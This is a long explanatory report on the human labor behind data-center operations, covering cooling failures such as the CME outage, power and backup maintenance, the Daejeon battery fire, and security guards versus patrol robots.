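The change overloaded the cooling system, though the building never lost power. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reported that temperatures inside passed 100°F (38°C) despite the cold outside. CME halted trading at about 8:40 p.m. Chicago time on Thanksgiving. The first repair attempts made things worse, and CME says they eventually caused several chillers to fail.

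CME had a backup site near New York but decided not to switch to it, because the available information pointed to a short outage. CyrusOne sent more people to Aurora, including senior engineers and its chief executive. They restarted several chillers at limited capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment. Futures trading fully reopened at 7:30 a.m. Chicago time, nearly 11 hours after the halt, according to Finance News Network's *CME resumes trading after data-center cooling failure halts global futures markets*. CME restored its remaining services by the end of the day.

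de Wet (2025), in *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market*, describes the site's cooling as "N+2", which means it had two more units than the load requires. Spares help when a single unit fails, but a mistake in how people operate the whole system can affect every unit at once.

The building where the outage happened is about 20 years old and lacked automation for critical functions, according to a Bloomberg article that Carrier Management reprinted. Industry executives told Bloomberg that the outage shows what can happen when a data center lacks basic automatic temperature controls and systems that can override human mistakes. Such controls might well have stopped the first error from spreading, but they could not have delivered and connected the temporary coolers.

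CyrusOne had outsourced the operation of cooling and power equipment at about 50 of its North American data centers to Jones Lang LaSalle, a property company. Some potential customers had gone elsewhere partly because they wanted more of CyrusOne's own staff on site for emergencies. It is not clear that outsourcing caused the mistake, since in-house staff can also skip steps. CyrusOne responded by rewriting its cold-weather procedures, putting more engineers on site, expanding training and adding spare cooling capacity, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

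Aurora is an older site that serves a financial exchange, so it is an imperfect guide to AI data centers. A new AI campus would probably have better controls, but its racks would overheat sooner once the cooling water became too warm.

### What software already controls

Ordinary software, with no AI, runs most cooling equipment from minute to minute. Trane's coolant distribution unit (CDU) adjusts its pumps to keep the flow or pressure steady and opens a valve to hold the coolant at the right temperature. It also keeps the coolant warm enough that moisture doesn't condense on the pipes. Its two pumps can take turns so that they wear evenly. Up to four CDUs can work as a group, and if one stops, another can start automatically. If they lose contact, each keeps its last settings and raises an alarm.

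People still have to check that these protections work, which is why the six-monthly service includes switching off a unit on purpose.

Software can also shut computers down before the heat damages them. *SDCC Cooling Outage in CDCE on 6/15/21* (Latif, 2021) describes a chilled-water failure at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Trouble began around 11 a.m., and monitoring software protected the computers in the affected room by shutting them down at about 1 p.m. The cooling came back only after the laboratory repaired the water system, which it had done by 2:30 p.m. The computers could restart once the room had cooled.

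AI can choose the settings that ordinary controllers then maintain. For example, Google announced in 2018 that it had given an AI system direct control of cooling at several of its data centers. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and sent its choices to the local control system, which checked them against safety limits. Operators could take back control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. The AI only changed settings, so Google still needed people to maintain and repair the equipment.

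*Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models six AI racks that share one CDU, with software that adjusts the coolant flow to each rack based on the jobs running there. The software has to limit how quickly it opens valves because a sudden change in pressure could damage the pipes.

Most operators don't yet trust AI with these decisions. In Uptime's 2026 survey, 31% said they would let a properly trained AI system adjust equipment settings, such as the target temperature for cooling, within fixed limits, down from 35% in 2025. Only 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment, up from 14%. But 71% would trust AI to analyze sensor data or rank alarms.

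Donnellan and colleagues think reports of AI errors in other businesses have made operators more cautious. Few operators have used AI designed for data centers, and those that have often keep the results private to protect a competitive advantage. The survey measures what operators would permit, not how well the AI would perform. Donnellan and colleagues expect the answers to change as more operators try the tools themselves.

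### The jobs without robots

Control of the cooling system is already highly automated, while its repair is mostly at level 0 on the Microsoft researchers' scale, with people doing the work by hand. No data center appears to have a robot in regular use that can do any of these jobs:

- change a CDU's filter or replace its pump
- find a leaking hose connection and reseal it
- take a coolant sample and top up the loop
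- repair a chiller or prepare a cooling tower for winter
- connect temporary cooling equipment in an emergency

Many of these jobs would be harder for a robot than reseating a transceiver. It would have to work with liquid under pressure, turn stiff fittings without stripping the threads, and detect small drips. A mistake with a transceiver may cut one network link, but a badly sealed filter could spray coolant over other equipment or leave several racks without cooling.

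There is also little financial reason to build such a robot. If one or two people can service every CDU at a site with 100,000 accelerators, a machine that did only this job would save little labor. Operators may benefit more from spare units and remotely controlled valves, which let them leave a broken pump until the next scheduled visit.

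## Maintaining the power supply and backup

A grid failure stops a data center's chillers and threatens its computers, so the site needs its own power before the racks overheat. It switches automatically from the grid to batteries and then to generators, usually in less than a minute. People do most of the work that keeps this equipment ready, from inspecting cables to ordering fuel.

### From the grid to the rack

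Power for a large campus usually arrives at more than 100,000 volts, because high-voltage lines lose less energy along the way. Transformers at the substation reduce this to tens of thousands of volts. The power then passes through switchgear, metal cabinets full of circuit breakers. When too much current flows, a breaker opens by itself within a fraction of a second and cuts off the faulty section, while the rest of the site keeps running.

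More transformers near the server halls reduce the voltage to a few hundred volts. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). In the most common design, the UPS converts alternating current to direct current, which keeps its batteries charged, and then converts it back, so the batteries are already connected when the grid fails. Power supplies in the racks reduce the voltage again for the chips.

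Most operators install more of this equipment than they need. In the 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 44% said their most common arrangement was "2N", or two complete sets of power equipment, and 40% said it was "N+1", or one spare unit. Duplicate equipment also makes maintenance easier, because technicians can switch off one set and service it while the other supplies the racks.

Not all AI training sites have full backup power, because a training job can resume from its last saved point after an outage. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that companies built some large sites quickly and with relatively little backup, much like cryptocurrency mines. More recent sites seem to have more backup.

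### The first minute of a grid failure

The times below are typical of a data center with diesel generators.

| Time after the failure | What happens automatically |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The UPS batteries supply the computers without a break, while chillers and any pumps without batteries stop |
| 1 to 5 seconds | The controls wait to see whether the grid recovers, then start the generators |
| About 10 seconds | The engines reach full speed and fall into step with one another so that they can share the load |
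| 10 to 60 seconds | Transfer switches disconnect the grid and connect the generators, the UPS stops drawing on its batteries, and the cooling restarts in stages |

When the grid comes back, the controls wait until it has been steady for some time and then return the load to it.

Someone has to intervene if one of these steps fails. UPS batteries often last only five to ten minutes at full load. A technician on site may have time to start an engine by hand or move the load to another generator, but someone driving in from home does not. If a breaker opened because of a short circuit, a technician has to find the fault before anyone closes the breaker again, because closing it too soon would send a huge current through the damaged equipment.

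### Which parts fail

Power problems are the most common cause of serious data center outages. Donnellan and colleagues report that 56% of 85 operators named power as the cause of their latest impactful outage, up from 45% of 96 operators in 2025. The samples are small enough that this increase could be due to chance. Power also accounted for more than half of such outages in 2023 and 2024, so 2025 may have been an unusual year.

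When a data center goes down after a grid failure, Uptime attributes the outage to whatever should have taken over, because a data center should be able to run without the grid. According to Donnellan and colleagues, a separate 2026 survey asked 129 respondents whose organizations had suffered major power-related outages to name up to three common causes. UPS failures were the most common answer (39%), followed by transfer switch failures (34%) and generator failures (28%).

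Many of these failures may have begun with a worker's mistake. An error during testing or maintenance can cause a UPS to fail or stop a generator from starting, but operators usually record the outage as a power problem. Of 220 respondents to a question in the same survey about human error in their serious outages, 92% said it had contributed at least a little and 31% said it had been a major factor. The most common problem was staff not following procedures, named by 59% of the 199 respondents to a further question.

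These answers cover outages of every kind, so they can't show how many power failures a machine would have prevented. They do suggest that extra maintenance has risks as well as benefits, because someone could leave a switch in the wrong position during any visit.

Equipment shortages add another risk. Some owners have bought used generators, transformers or UPS systems, or have turned to suppliers that had not worked on data centers before. Donnellan and colleagues write that industry insiders believe these substitutes have contributed to several failures. There is little evidence about AI sites in particular, since most of the large ones opened only recently.

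### Routine maintenance

Two standards from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), an American standards body, show roughly what the routine work involves. NFPA 70B covers the maintenance of electrical equipment. Its 2023 edition turned recommendations into requirements and bases maintenance intervals on the equipment's condition. NFPA 110 covers emergency generators. It applies mainly where the law requires backup power to protect lives, as in hospitals, but data centers can also use its maintenance schedule for generators that protect only computers.

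| Work | Interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scan electrical equipment with an infrared camera | Every 12 months, or every 6 if it is in poor condition | NFPA 70B |
| Service and test circuit breakers | Typically every 5 years, 3 years or 1 year, from best condition to worst | NFPA 70B |
| Inspect generators and their starter batteries | Every week | NFPA 110 |
| Run generators under load and operate the transfer switches | Every month, with a run of at least 30 minutes | NFPA 110 |
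| Test the quality of diesel fuel | At least once a year | NFPA 110 |
| Replace UPS batteries | Roughly every 5 years for lead-acid, 10 or more for lithium-ion | Typical battery life |

An infrared scan finds loose or corroded connections, which resist the current and heat up. The heat in watts equals the current squared times the resistance. At 1,000 amperes, an extra resistance of 0.0001 ohms produces 100 watts of heat at the joint, enough to damage it over time. The equipment has to be running during the scan, because a joint with no current stays cool.

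A breaker may sit closed for years, so technicians must test it to know that it will open. They isolate it, remove it from its cabinet or connect test equipment, and send a measured current through it to see how quickly it trips. They also clean and lubricate the moving parts.

Generators need a substantial load during tests because a lightly loaded diesel engine stays too cool to burn all its fuel, and the residue builds up in the exhaust. NFPA 110 calls for the monthly test to reach at least 30% of the generator's rated power or the manufacturer's minimum exhaust temperature. If it reaches neither, the generator needs a longer test once a year. For this test, technicians often connect a load bank, a large electric heater that uses the generator's power.

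The example site with 100,000 accelerators needs about 194 MW for its racks, or about 252 MW if cooling and other uses add 30%. It would need 84 generators of 3 MW each to carry the full load, and perhaps 100 with spares. If each generator takes one technician 15 minutes for a weekly inspection and an hour for a monthly test, 100 generators would require 2,500 hours of work a year, or about 1.4 full-time employees. Working in pairs would raise that to just under three. These times are assumptions, and the estimate excludes repairs, oil changes and work on the rest of the electrical system.

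Like servicing cooling units, routine electrical work is therefore a small part of a large site's labor. But only electricians can do it, and they are already in short supply.

### Why the work needs qualified people

Workers near switchgear risk electric shock and a less well-known danger, arc flash, in which current jumps through the air. A dropped tool or a failing part can set it off. The arc can reach thousands of degrees and throw out molten metal, and it can burn people who never touched the equipment.

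US workplace rules generally require employers to switch equipment off before anyone works on it. The exceptions include jobs that are impossible with the power off, such as some kinds of testing. To make equipment safe, a worker typically has to:

1. Identify every source of power, including batteries and generators.
2. Switch off the load and open the breakers or switches.
3. Lock the switches open and attach a tag, so that nobody can turn the power back on.
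4. Release stored energy, for example in capacitors.
5. Test that no voltage remains, after checking that the tester works.

Only a qualified person, someone trained in both the equipment and its hazards, may do the last step. A third standard, NFPA 70E, covers electrical safety at work. It includes methods for calculating how far away an arc could burn someone and what protective clothing a worker needs within that distance.

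These rules protect workers, so they don't rule out having a machine do the job while people stay away. But a robot could still cause an arc that destroys the switchgear. UPS batteries are especially hard to make safe because they hold energy that keeps their terminals live even after workers disconnect them from the rest of the system.

### The Daejeon battery fire

On September 26, 2025, sparks started a fire while a crew was moving UPS batteries at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, one of the South Korean government's main data centers. The site opened in 2005 with a separate battery room in its basement but later put batteries in the server rooms, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan from the country's AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). After a fire at a private data center in 2022, the agency decided to move its lithium-ion batteries back to the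 basement. The batteries that caught fire dated from 2012 or 2013 and were past their recommended 10-year life, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Another Lithium Battery Accident... Industry on High Alert*.

State auditors later found that the contractors had not followed basic safety steps. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) describes how one of the two contracted companies passed its share of the work to a third, which hired two firms not registered for electrical work. Those firms worked without the battery manufacturer's help, started taking the battery racks apart without fully cutting the power, and didn't properly insulate the cable ends. The auditors think the sparks began between two of the racks.

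Thirteen workers were in the fifth-floor server room when the fire began at about 8:15 p.m. One had minor burns, and about 100 people left the building safely, according to The Korea Times (2025). The room's gas system couldn't put the fire out because lithium-ion batteries produce their own oxygen as they burn. *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the center's staff asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment for fear of damaging it. An official had turned down a fire inspection five months before the fire because the server rooms were a security zone.

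The power to the burning room stayed on until 11:02 p.m., nearly three hours after the fire started. The shutdown of the other computers lasted from 2:50 to 6:20 the next morning. The Asia Business Daily's *Occurred While Power Was Being Cut Off for Battery Replacement* reports that the fire service sent about 170 people and 63 vehicles. Firefighters contained the fire after about 10 hours and put it out after nearly 22. The fire destroyed 384 batteries.

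All 709 government systems at the site stopped, including the postal service's website and the mobile identity card. The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reported that officials first counted 647 and could correct the count only after restoring their management software. The burned room held just 96 systems, but many in other rooms depended on equipment on the same floor. The government also lost about 858 terabytes of officials' files, which had no backup.

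Recovery took 95 days, and much of it was physical work:

- **September 28:** Crews restored cooling and humidity control on the lower floors by 5:30 a.m. Network equipment started at 11:25 a.m., and work on the government systems themselves began at 8 p.m.
- **October 5 to 17:** Workers finished removing dust from one of the other fifth-floor server rooms, restored its power on October 11, and then cleaned eight storage machines in the room next door.
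- **November 14:** The 693 systems that stayed in Daejeon were all running again.
- **December 30:** The last of 16 systems that the government had moved to its data center in Daegu were back in service.

Officials planned to repair the fifth floor's power equipment in 10 days instead of the usual month. They sent about 20 extra ministry staff and some trainees, and asked for experts from companies including Samsung SDS and LG CNS, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Central Disaster Headquarters Requests Support from Private Experts*. A former official told the AI strategy committee that the agency already had about 300 civil servants and 1,000 contract workers.

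Two emergency budgets provided 178.2 billion won (about $133 million) for the recovery. About 12.8 billion won of this, or 7%, was earmarked for recovery workers' wages. The true labor share was higher, because the money for building repairs and new equipment would also have paid workers. The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, including the cost to society.

Poor planning slowed the recovery. The agency had set no target times for restoring its most important systems, so it began with the most damaged rooms. Twelve of the 58 systems that should have come first took more than three weeks to restore.

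Daejeon was an aging government site, and an AI company might have isolated the batteries properly and kept copies of its data elsewhere. But many new data centers also use lithium-ion batteries. Donnellan and colleagues report that major data center fires have gradually increased and that lithium-ion UPS batteries are a clear factor, although the rapid construction of new sites may explain part of the increase. South Korea now requires public data centers to put fire-resistant walls between batteries and computers. Automatic controls could also cut the power to a burning room sooner, but people would still have to remove the batteries and clean soot from the machines that survive.

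### How long the fuel lasts

A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy. A large generator turns about 38% of that into electricity, so it burns about 0.26 liters for each kilowatt-hour. At 100 MW, or 100,000 kilowatts, this comes to:

100,000 × 0.26 = 26,000 liters an hour

A road tanker holds roughly 30,000 liters, so a 100 MW site running entirely on diesel would need nearly one tanker an hour. The table gives the same calculation for larger sites.

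| Site | Liters an hour | Tankers a day | Fuel for 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 26,000 | 21 | 1.2 million liters |
| Example site, 252 MW | 66,000 | 52 | 3.1 million liters |
| A site the size of Fairwater's first facility, 480 MW | 125,000 | 100 | 6.0 million liters |

The Uptime Institute's design standard requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and operators commonly keep enough for one or two days. Without fuel deliveries, a typical data center running on generators at full load would stop within about 48 hours. An operator could stretch the fuel by shutting down most of the computers. At a tenth of the load, a two-day supply would last only about 10 to 12 days if every generator kept running, because generators are much less efficient at low load. Switching off the unneeded generators could extend this to nearly 20 days.

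A fuel delivery needs a driver to bring the fuel and connect the hose, and someone at the site to open the gate, check the tank level and watch for spills. Deliveries could be harder to get during a long regional blackout because hospitals and other data centers would want fuel at the same time. Only 65% of the 310 respondents to Uptime's resiliency survey said that their risk assessments covered fuel supplies.

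Stored diesel also needs maintenance. Water collects at the bottom of the tank, and microbes can grow where it meets the fuel, producing sludge that blocks filters. Pumps can circulate the fuel through a filter automatically, but workers still take samples, drain the water and change the filters.

### Gas turbines at AI campuses

Some AI companies generate their own power because they can't get a large enough grid connection in time. xAI, now part of SpaceX, brought gas turbines to its first Memphis data center in 2024, and Abilene has a turbine plant for backup. Gas arrives by pipeline, so the site doesn't need tankers, but it usually stores little or no gas. In February 2021, freezing weather in Texas disrupted gas supplies and helped force power plants to shut down.

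A turbine that runs continuously needs more attention than a diesel generator that runs a few hours a year. Operators watch its temperature, vibration and emissions. Technicians change air filters, wash dirt from the compressor blades and put a small camera inside the engine to look for cracks. In common turbines based on aircraft engines, the hottest parts need an overhaul after about 25,000 hours, or just under three years of constant use. A specialist crew can replace the whole engine with a spare within days, then send the old one to a workshop.

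A plant needs about 10 employees to keep two operators on duty at all times. It would also need mechanics, electricians and instrument technicians, though most of them could work during the day. Some small power plants already run with nobody in the control room because operators start and stop them remotely. A turbine plant might therefore add between a few workers and a few dozen, compared with the nearly 1,700 that Oracle forecast for the whole Abilene site.

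It is too early to know how reliable such plants will be. Donnellan and colleagues point in particular to plants that data center owners run themselves, without a power company. They add that the risk could grow if owners also sell power to the grid or cut their own use when the grid is short of electricity.

### Sensors, remote tools and robots

Permanent sensors can take over part of the inspection work. Temperature sensors on cable joints can detect a loose connection months before the next infrared scan. Battery monitors measure the voltage, temperature and internal resistance of each battery, which helps operators replace weak ones before they fail. A generator's controller can start the monthly test by itself and record the results, but a technician beside the engine may notice a leak that the controller has no sensor for.

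Other tools keep people away from danger. Operators can open and close many breakers from a control room. Removing a breaker from its cabinet is riskier, because its contacts separate from live metal as it slides out. A technician can attach a motor to the cabinet, walk to a safe distance and move the breaker by remote control. This doesn't save much labor, since the technician still has to bring the motor, attach it and take the breaker away. The tool belongs at level 1 (operator assistance) on the Microsoft researchers' scale.

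Robots with infrared cameras already inspect some electrical substations, traveling on wheels or rails and photographing gauges. Inside a data center, they could share the work with patrol robots. But most switchgear has solid metal doors, so a robot can't see the joints inside unless the manufacturer has fitted windows that let infrared through. When a robot finds a hot joint, an electrician has to isolate the equipment and tighten the connection.

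Software could decide how to reroute power during such repairs, but few operators would let AI change the configuration of their electrical equipment. No data center is known to regularly use robots to replace UPS batteries. Lithium-ion batteries need replacing less often than lead-acid ones, and some newer UPS systems have battery modules that slide into a cabinet and connect at the back. A robot could handle these connections much more easily than the bolted cables in older systems, but a module can weigh tens of kilograms, and the robot would still have to handle damaged ones safely.

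## Guarding the site and admitting visitors

Outside specialists do much of the work on a data center's pumps, generators and batteries, and each must pass through the gate, the front entrance and several locked doors. Machines check most badges and monitor the doors. Guards handle exceptions, accompany visitors and respond to alarms.

In a 2017 survey of Uptime Institute members, 94% had guards on duty at all hours (Heslin and Lawrence, *Physical security*, 2019). Most of the operators Heslin and Lawrence interviewed spent 5% to 8% of their operating budget on physical security, but one spent 30%. Guards are often among the lowest-paid people on the site.

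### From the fence to the server cage

Large operators secure their sites in layers, with stricter checks closer to the servers. The table draws on Microsoft's description of its data centers, Google's *Protecting the world’s data with industry-leading security*, and the interviews by Heslin and Lawrence.

| Place | What machines do | What guards do |
|---|---|---|
| Fence and grounds | Thermal cameras and sensors detect people, even at night | Patrol, challenge intruders and call the police |
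| Gate | Barriers stop vehicles | Check drivers against a list of expected visitors and, at some sites, search vehicles |
| Building entrance | Readers check a badge and an eye or fingerprint | Check identity documents, hand out visitor badges and deal with anyone the readers reject |
| Loading dock | Software tracks what arrives and leaves | Watch the unloading and inspect anything unusual |
| Server hall | Metal detectors screen people on the way in and out, and cameras film both sides of every rack | Stop unapproved devices and escort visitors |
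| Customer's cage | Electronic locks admit only people the customer has approved | Enforce the rules from outside, since they may need the customer's permission to enter |
| Control room | Software shows live video when a door alarm goes off | Decide whether the alarm is serious and send someone |

Machines can handle most of an ordinary employee's arrival. *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center, but I did* (Wong, 2020) describes some tube-shaped doors at Google that hold one person at a time, check the person's badge and scan their eyes. If a door stays open too long, the system alerts the guards. At Microsoft, permission to enter lasts only for an approved period, and a visitor's badge expires within 24 hours even if the visitor takes it home.

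Guards matter more when a case doesn't fit the rules. An engineer may arrive for an urgent repair with a work order for the wrong building, or a scanner may reject someone it should admit. Early users of biometric readers complained to Heslin and Lawrence about false readings and alarms, especially from cheaper models. A guard in another city could speak to the engineer over video and unlock the door, but could not search a toolbox or stop someone who walked in anyway.

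Deliveries need similar checks. Wong writes that Google keeps its loading docks separate from the rest of the building and requires a guard whenever a shipment arrives or leaves. Microsoft requires data center managers to approve equipment brought in for maintenance. Software can match a delivery with an order, but someone still has to open a suspicious box. The gate might be busiest during a long blackout, when the example site with 100,000 accelerators would need a fuel tanker about every 28 minutes.

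Guards also respond to fire alarms. They can open the gates for firefighters and tell them who is still inside and which rooms contain batteries. A remote operator could get the same information from the entry log and building plans, and many buildings have a locked box of keys for firefighters, but a remote operator can't lead a crew through an unfamiliar building.

### Robot dogs on patrol

Companies have done more to automate perimeter patrols than any other part of a guard's job. Novva, a data center company, was an early user of four-legged patrol robots. It worked with Brigham Young University and Boston Dynamics to adapt Boston Dynamics' Spot robot for its 100-acre campus in West Jordan, Utah, according to Utah Business' *Novva Data Centers deploy “robot dogs” to monitor facility*. Novva's chief executive told Utah Business that people would find it difficult to patrol such a large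 campus regularly, and that the robots could also take reliable temperature readings. These are the company's reasons for buying the robots, so they are weak evidence of how much guard time the robots saved.

Another data center company, Switch, began developing a wheeled robot with cameras and heat sensors. It travels by itself, but a person takes control remotely when something happens.

A break-in at a California utility yard in December 2023 shows how robots, remote operators and on-site guards divide the work. ASIS International's *Lessons Learned from Letting the DroneDogs Out* describes how a patrol robot from Asylon, which builds on Spot, came across a woman who had cut through the fence with bolt cutters. She threw rocks at the robot, tried to push it over and chased it around the yard. A remote operator saw this on video and alerted the guards on site. As they began to respond,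 the woman left without the copper cable she had tried to steal.

The robot found the intruder and kept her busy, but it couldn't detain her or repair the fence. Boston Dynamics' license forbids customers from arming its robots. Asylon co-founder Brent McLaughlin told ASIS International that customers want to "backfill humans" rather than replace them. He said Asylon's largest customer could afford only about 75% of the guard hours it needed.

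The sellers' financial claims are harder to check. According to Fortune (2026), Boston Dynamics told Business Insider that Spot costs $175,000 to $300,000 and pays for itself within two years. Each robot would have to save $87,500 to $150,000 a year to do that. The median American guard earns about $38,400, according to DoNews' *美国机器狗替代保安降本增效，引发就业结构变革* (2026), a machine-written summary of another Business Insider report. A robot would have to save the wages of about two to four of the five guards needed to fill one round-the-clock post. Replacing a guard also saves employers taxes and agency fees, but robots need repairs and remote operators.

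DoNews also repeats a claim that using a robot instead of guards saves $80,000 to $130,000 a year per post. A recent contract is better evidence of the price. Koetsier (2026), in *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever*, reports that Asylon and the security company Securitas will supply 26 robotic systems to an unnamed American infrastructure organization for $17 million over five years. That is about $131,000 per system per year, compared with $192,000 in wages for five guards at median pay. The systems include drones and robot dogs, and will work with people on site and at a remote center. The customer saves money only if the systems let it employ fewer guards than it otherwise would.

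Data center owners may value the robots more as inspectors than as guards. Boston Dynamics says these customers want them for industrial inspection, site mapping and construction monitoring, and Fortune adds that they could help managers find puddles and leaks. A robot that checks equipment while patrolling the fence saves a facilities engineer some walking, but it also needs maintenance. McLaughlin said that several Asylon robots had each walked more than 10,000 miles at customers' sites, with some failures.

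### Rules that require people on site

Most security standards let operators choose between guards and machines, but some rules do call for a person. The table compares requirements from several kinds of organization:

- **Government:** NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalog of security measures from the US standards agency, written mainly for federal computer systems.
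- **Industry:** The payment card industry sets rules for places that hold card data, and the Uptime Institute's *Data Center Site Infrastructure Tier Standard* (2010) covers how well a site's owner runs it.
- **Fire and insurance:** Many American states and cities adopt the International Fire Code, and insurers can add a standard clause about security patrols to a property policy.

| Rule | What it requires | Could remote staff meet it? |
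|---|---|---|
| NIST, entry | "Physical access control systems or devices", "guards", or both | Yes, with locks, cameras and someone monitoring them |
| NIST, visitors | "Escort visitors and control visitor activity" when the organization's own rules call for it | Only for visitors whom those rules allow in without an escort |
| Payment card standard | An escort for visitors at all times in areas that hold card data | No |
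| Uptime Institute, operations | "24 x 7 staff presence: minimum of 1 qualified FTE" (full-time equivalent) | No |
| Fire code, when fire protection is out of service | If the fire official requires it, evacuation or a watch that makes "constant patrols" | Yes if the building is empty, otherwise no |
| Insurer's patrol clause | "Hourly rounds covering the entire building" when the premises are not operating | No, unless the insurer accepts a robot patrol |

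NIST sets its rule on entry in *PE-3 Physical Access Control*. A related control, *PE-6 Monitoring Physical Access*, allows software to respond to a break-in by notifying the police and locking doors. Under guidance at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, people with permanent credentials don't count as visitors, so a regular contractor may not need an escort. The guidance also allows administrative staff to act as guards.

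NIST has an optional measure on continuous guarding for sites that want more protection. The older version, reproduced in Cloudaware's *PE-3 (3) CONTINUOUS GUARDS*, accepted "guards and/or alarms" at every entrance around the clock. The current version, listed by Open Security Architecture, calls for guards. NIST leaves this measure out of its standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-risk systems.

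Audits often matter more than government rules for commercial data centers. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) says data center security mainly follows the System and Organization Controls, a set of auditing guidelines from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. These audits test the controls a company says it uses. A company could replace its night guards with remote monitoring if it still kept unauthorized people out, but a company that has promised guards has to show the auditor that they were there.

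The Uptime Institute's staffing rule concerns engineers who can operate the power and cooling equipment. The standard excludes security, so a guard would not satisfy the rule. For sites that need high reliability (Tier III or IV on Uptime's four-step scale), *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations* (Van Loo, 2015) recommends at least one or two qualified operators at all hours. The rule is voluntary, and Uptime certifies the equipment separately from the staffing, so a site with no staff present could hold a Tier III certificate but would fail the staffing part of the operations standard.

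Some data centers already have guards on site when no engineer is present. Van Loo describes one where technicians did maintenance two or three days a week and security staff watched the alarms the rest of the time. When an alarm went off, the guards had to call a technician and rely on spare equipment until one arrived.

Fire rules mostly create temporary jobs. A building's alarms can report to a monitoring center elsewhere, but someone normally has to watch for fire during welding and for at least half an hour afterward. If the policy includes the insurer's patrol clause, the insurer can refuse to pay for a fire that starts after the owner stops the patrols without telling it. Owners of large data centers usually negotiate their own policies, so another insurer's terms may differ.

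Customers can demand more security than any of these rules require. Heslin and Lawrence report that some colocation customers write exacting security requirements into their requests for bids, and that visible guards help reassure them. Cloud companies also expect high standards from their landlords. Google Cloud says it adds its own biometric checks, cameras and metal detectors to the landlord's security measures. An owner who wanted to remove the guards might have to renegotiate with every tenant.

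### How repairs create work for guards

Any contractor without a permanent badge may need an escort until the work is finished. At the example site, servicing the coolant distribution units takes about 2,300 hours a year. If outside engineers did all of this work, each working alone, escorting them would take another 2,300 hours, the equivalent of 1.3 full-time employees.

Escort time depends heavily on the site's rules. Most operators interviewed by Heslin and Lawrence escort contractors throughout the visit, but at least two take them to the right place and leave them to work. If that took half an hour per visit, the same 288 services would need only 144 hours of escort time. Some operators think the extra supervision of trained contractors isn't worth the money. Others use escorts to prevent accidents as well as theft, since a contractor may work on the wrong machine, press an emergency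 power button or enter a room with electrical hazards.

Automating repairs would therefore also reduce security work, but mainly where machines replace outside engineers. A robot that reseats GPUs would save few escort hours if the site's own technicians, who have permanent badges, used to do that job. It might add escort hours if its manufacturer had to send people to repair it.

Fewer visitors would not remove the need to respond to intruders. Generators, cooling towers and substations often stand outdoors, where an intruder can damage them without entering the building. To prevent the damage, a guard or police officer has to arrive before the intruder finishes:

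time to notice + time to arrive < time the intruder needs

Suppose an intruder needs five minutes to cut the fence and reach a generator, and a camera raises the alarm after one minute. A guard who is three minutes away can get there in time, but police who are 15 minutes away cannot. Stronger fences and locked enclosures give the police longer to arrive. A guard's arrival may not be enough to stop the intruder, because most guards are unarmed, especially outside the United States, and are generally trained to call the police if they expect violence.

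Attacks have been rare. Heslin and Lawrence report that about 50 Uptime members recorded 10 attempts to get onto a site and two successful intrusions over five years. In nearly 20 years of incident reports, Uptime had not recorded an outage caused by malicious action. These figures predate the largest AI campuses, whose equipment is a more valuable target. Thieves in Iceland once stole about 600 servers to mine bitcoin, and a modern AI server is worth far more than one of those.

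## Data centers that have run without staff on site

A few data centers run with no guards, technicians or engineers inside. Most are small sites that someone can drive to when equipment fails, and some are sealed vessels on the seabed. No large AI campus is known to run this way.

The industry calls a data center that runs without staff on site a lights-out data center, because the machines can run in the dark. Managers disagree about what the term means, according to TechTarget's *The road to automation*. The term can refer to three arrangements that require very different amounts of automation.

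| Arrangement | What happens when a part breaks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on site at night or on weekends | The repair waits for the next shift, or someone on call drives in | Sites that only have daytime staff |
| Nobody on site between visits | A technician comes for an urgent fault or when enough repairs have built up | EdgeConneX's small regional sites |
| Nobody able to enter | The part stays broken until the operator retrieves the whole data center | Microsoft's Project Natick and China's underwater modules |

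The first two arrangements reduce the number of people on site but still have a repair crew. Only the third shows how equipment performs when repair is impossible, as it would be for much of the hardware in an orbital data center.

As of 2024, the vast majority of data centers still depended on people on site, according to Data Center Knowledge's *What Is an Unmanned Data Center, and Should You Use One?* The unattended ones are mostly small "edge" facilities, which companies place close to users to reduce delays. They can go weeks or months between visits while one remote team watches several of them, but a serious fault may take longer to fix.

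### Early attempts

HP announced in 2006 that it would move to lights-out data centers, according to Data Center Frontier's *Will Robots Usher in the Lights-Out Data Center?* The plan was part of a project to combine 85 data centers into six. HP completed the consolidation, but there is little public evidence that the six sites ran without staff.

In 2011, AOL was working on small, unattended data centers that it wanted to place near its readers. Ten years later, DatacenterDynamics counted the project as a failure, but one of its ideas lasted. Operators now often receive racks with the servers already installed, which leaves less assembly work for people on site.

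EdgeConneX had reason to avoid permanent staff at its early sites, which used only about 2 MW each. Its chief information officer, Lance Devin, told DCD that he couldn't afford three engineers, 17 security people and two maintenance workers at a site that small. Those 22 people would be 11 per megawatt, compared with one or two per megawatt at a large campus.

EdgeConneX watches the power and cooling equipment remotely and sends people only when needed. Customers control their own computers. When a customer's engineer visits, a remote operator can open the doors, so the engineer may never meet anyone from EdgeConneX.

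EdgeConneX showed that small data centers could run without a permanent crew. Small customers accepted this, but large ones didn't trust it, and some customers paid for a crew anyway. Vice president Jeff King told DCD that Fortune 500 companies would say "okay that's great, but we're going to add staff."

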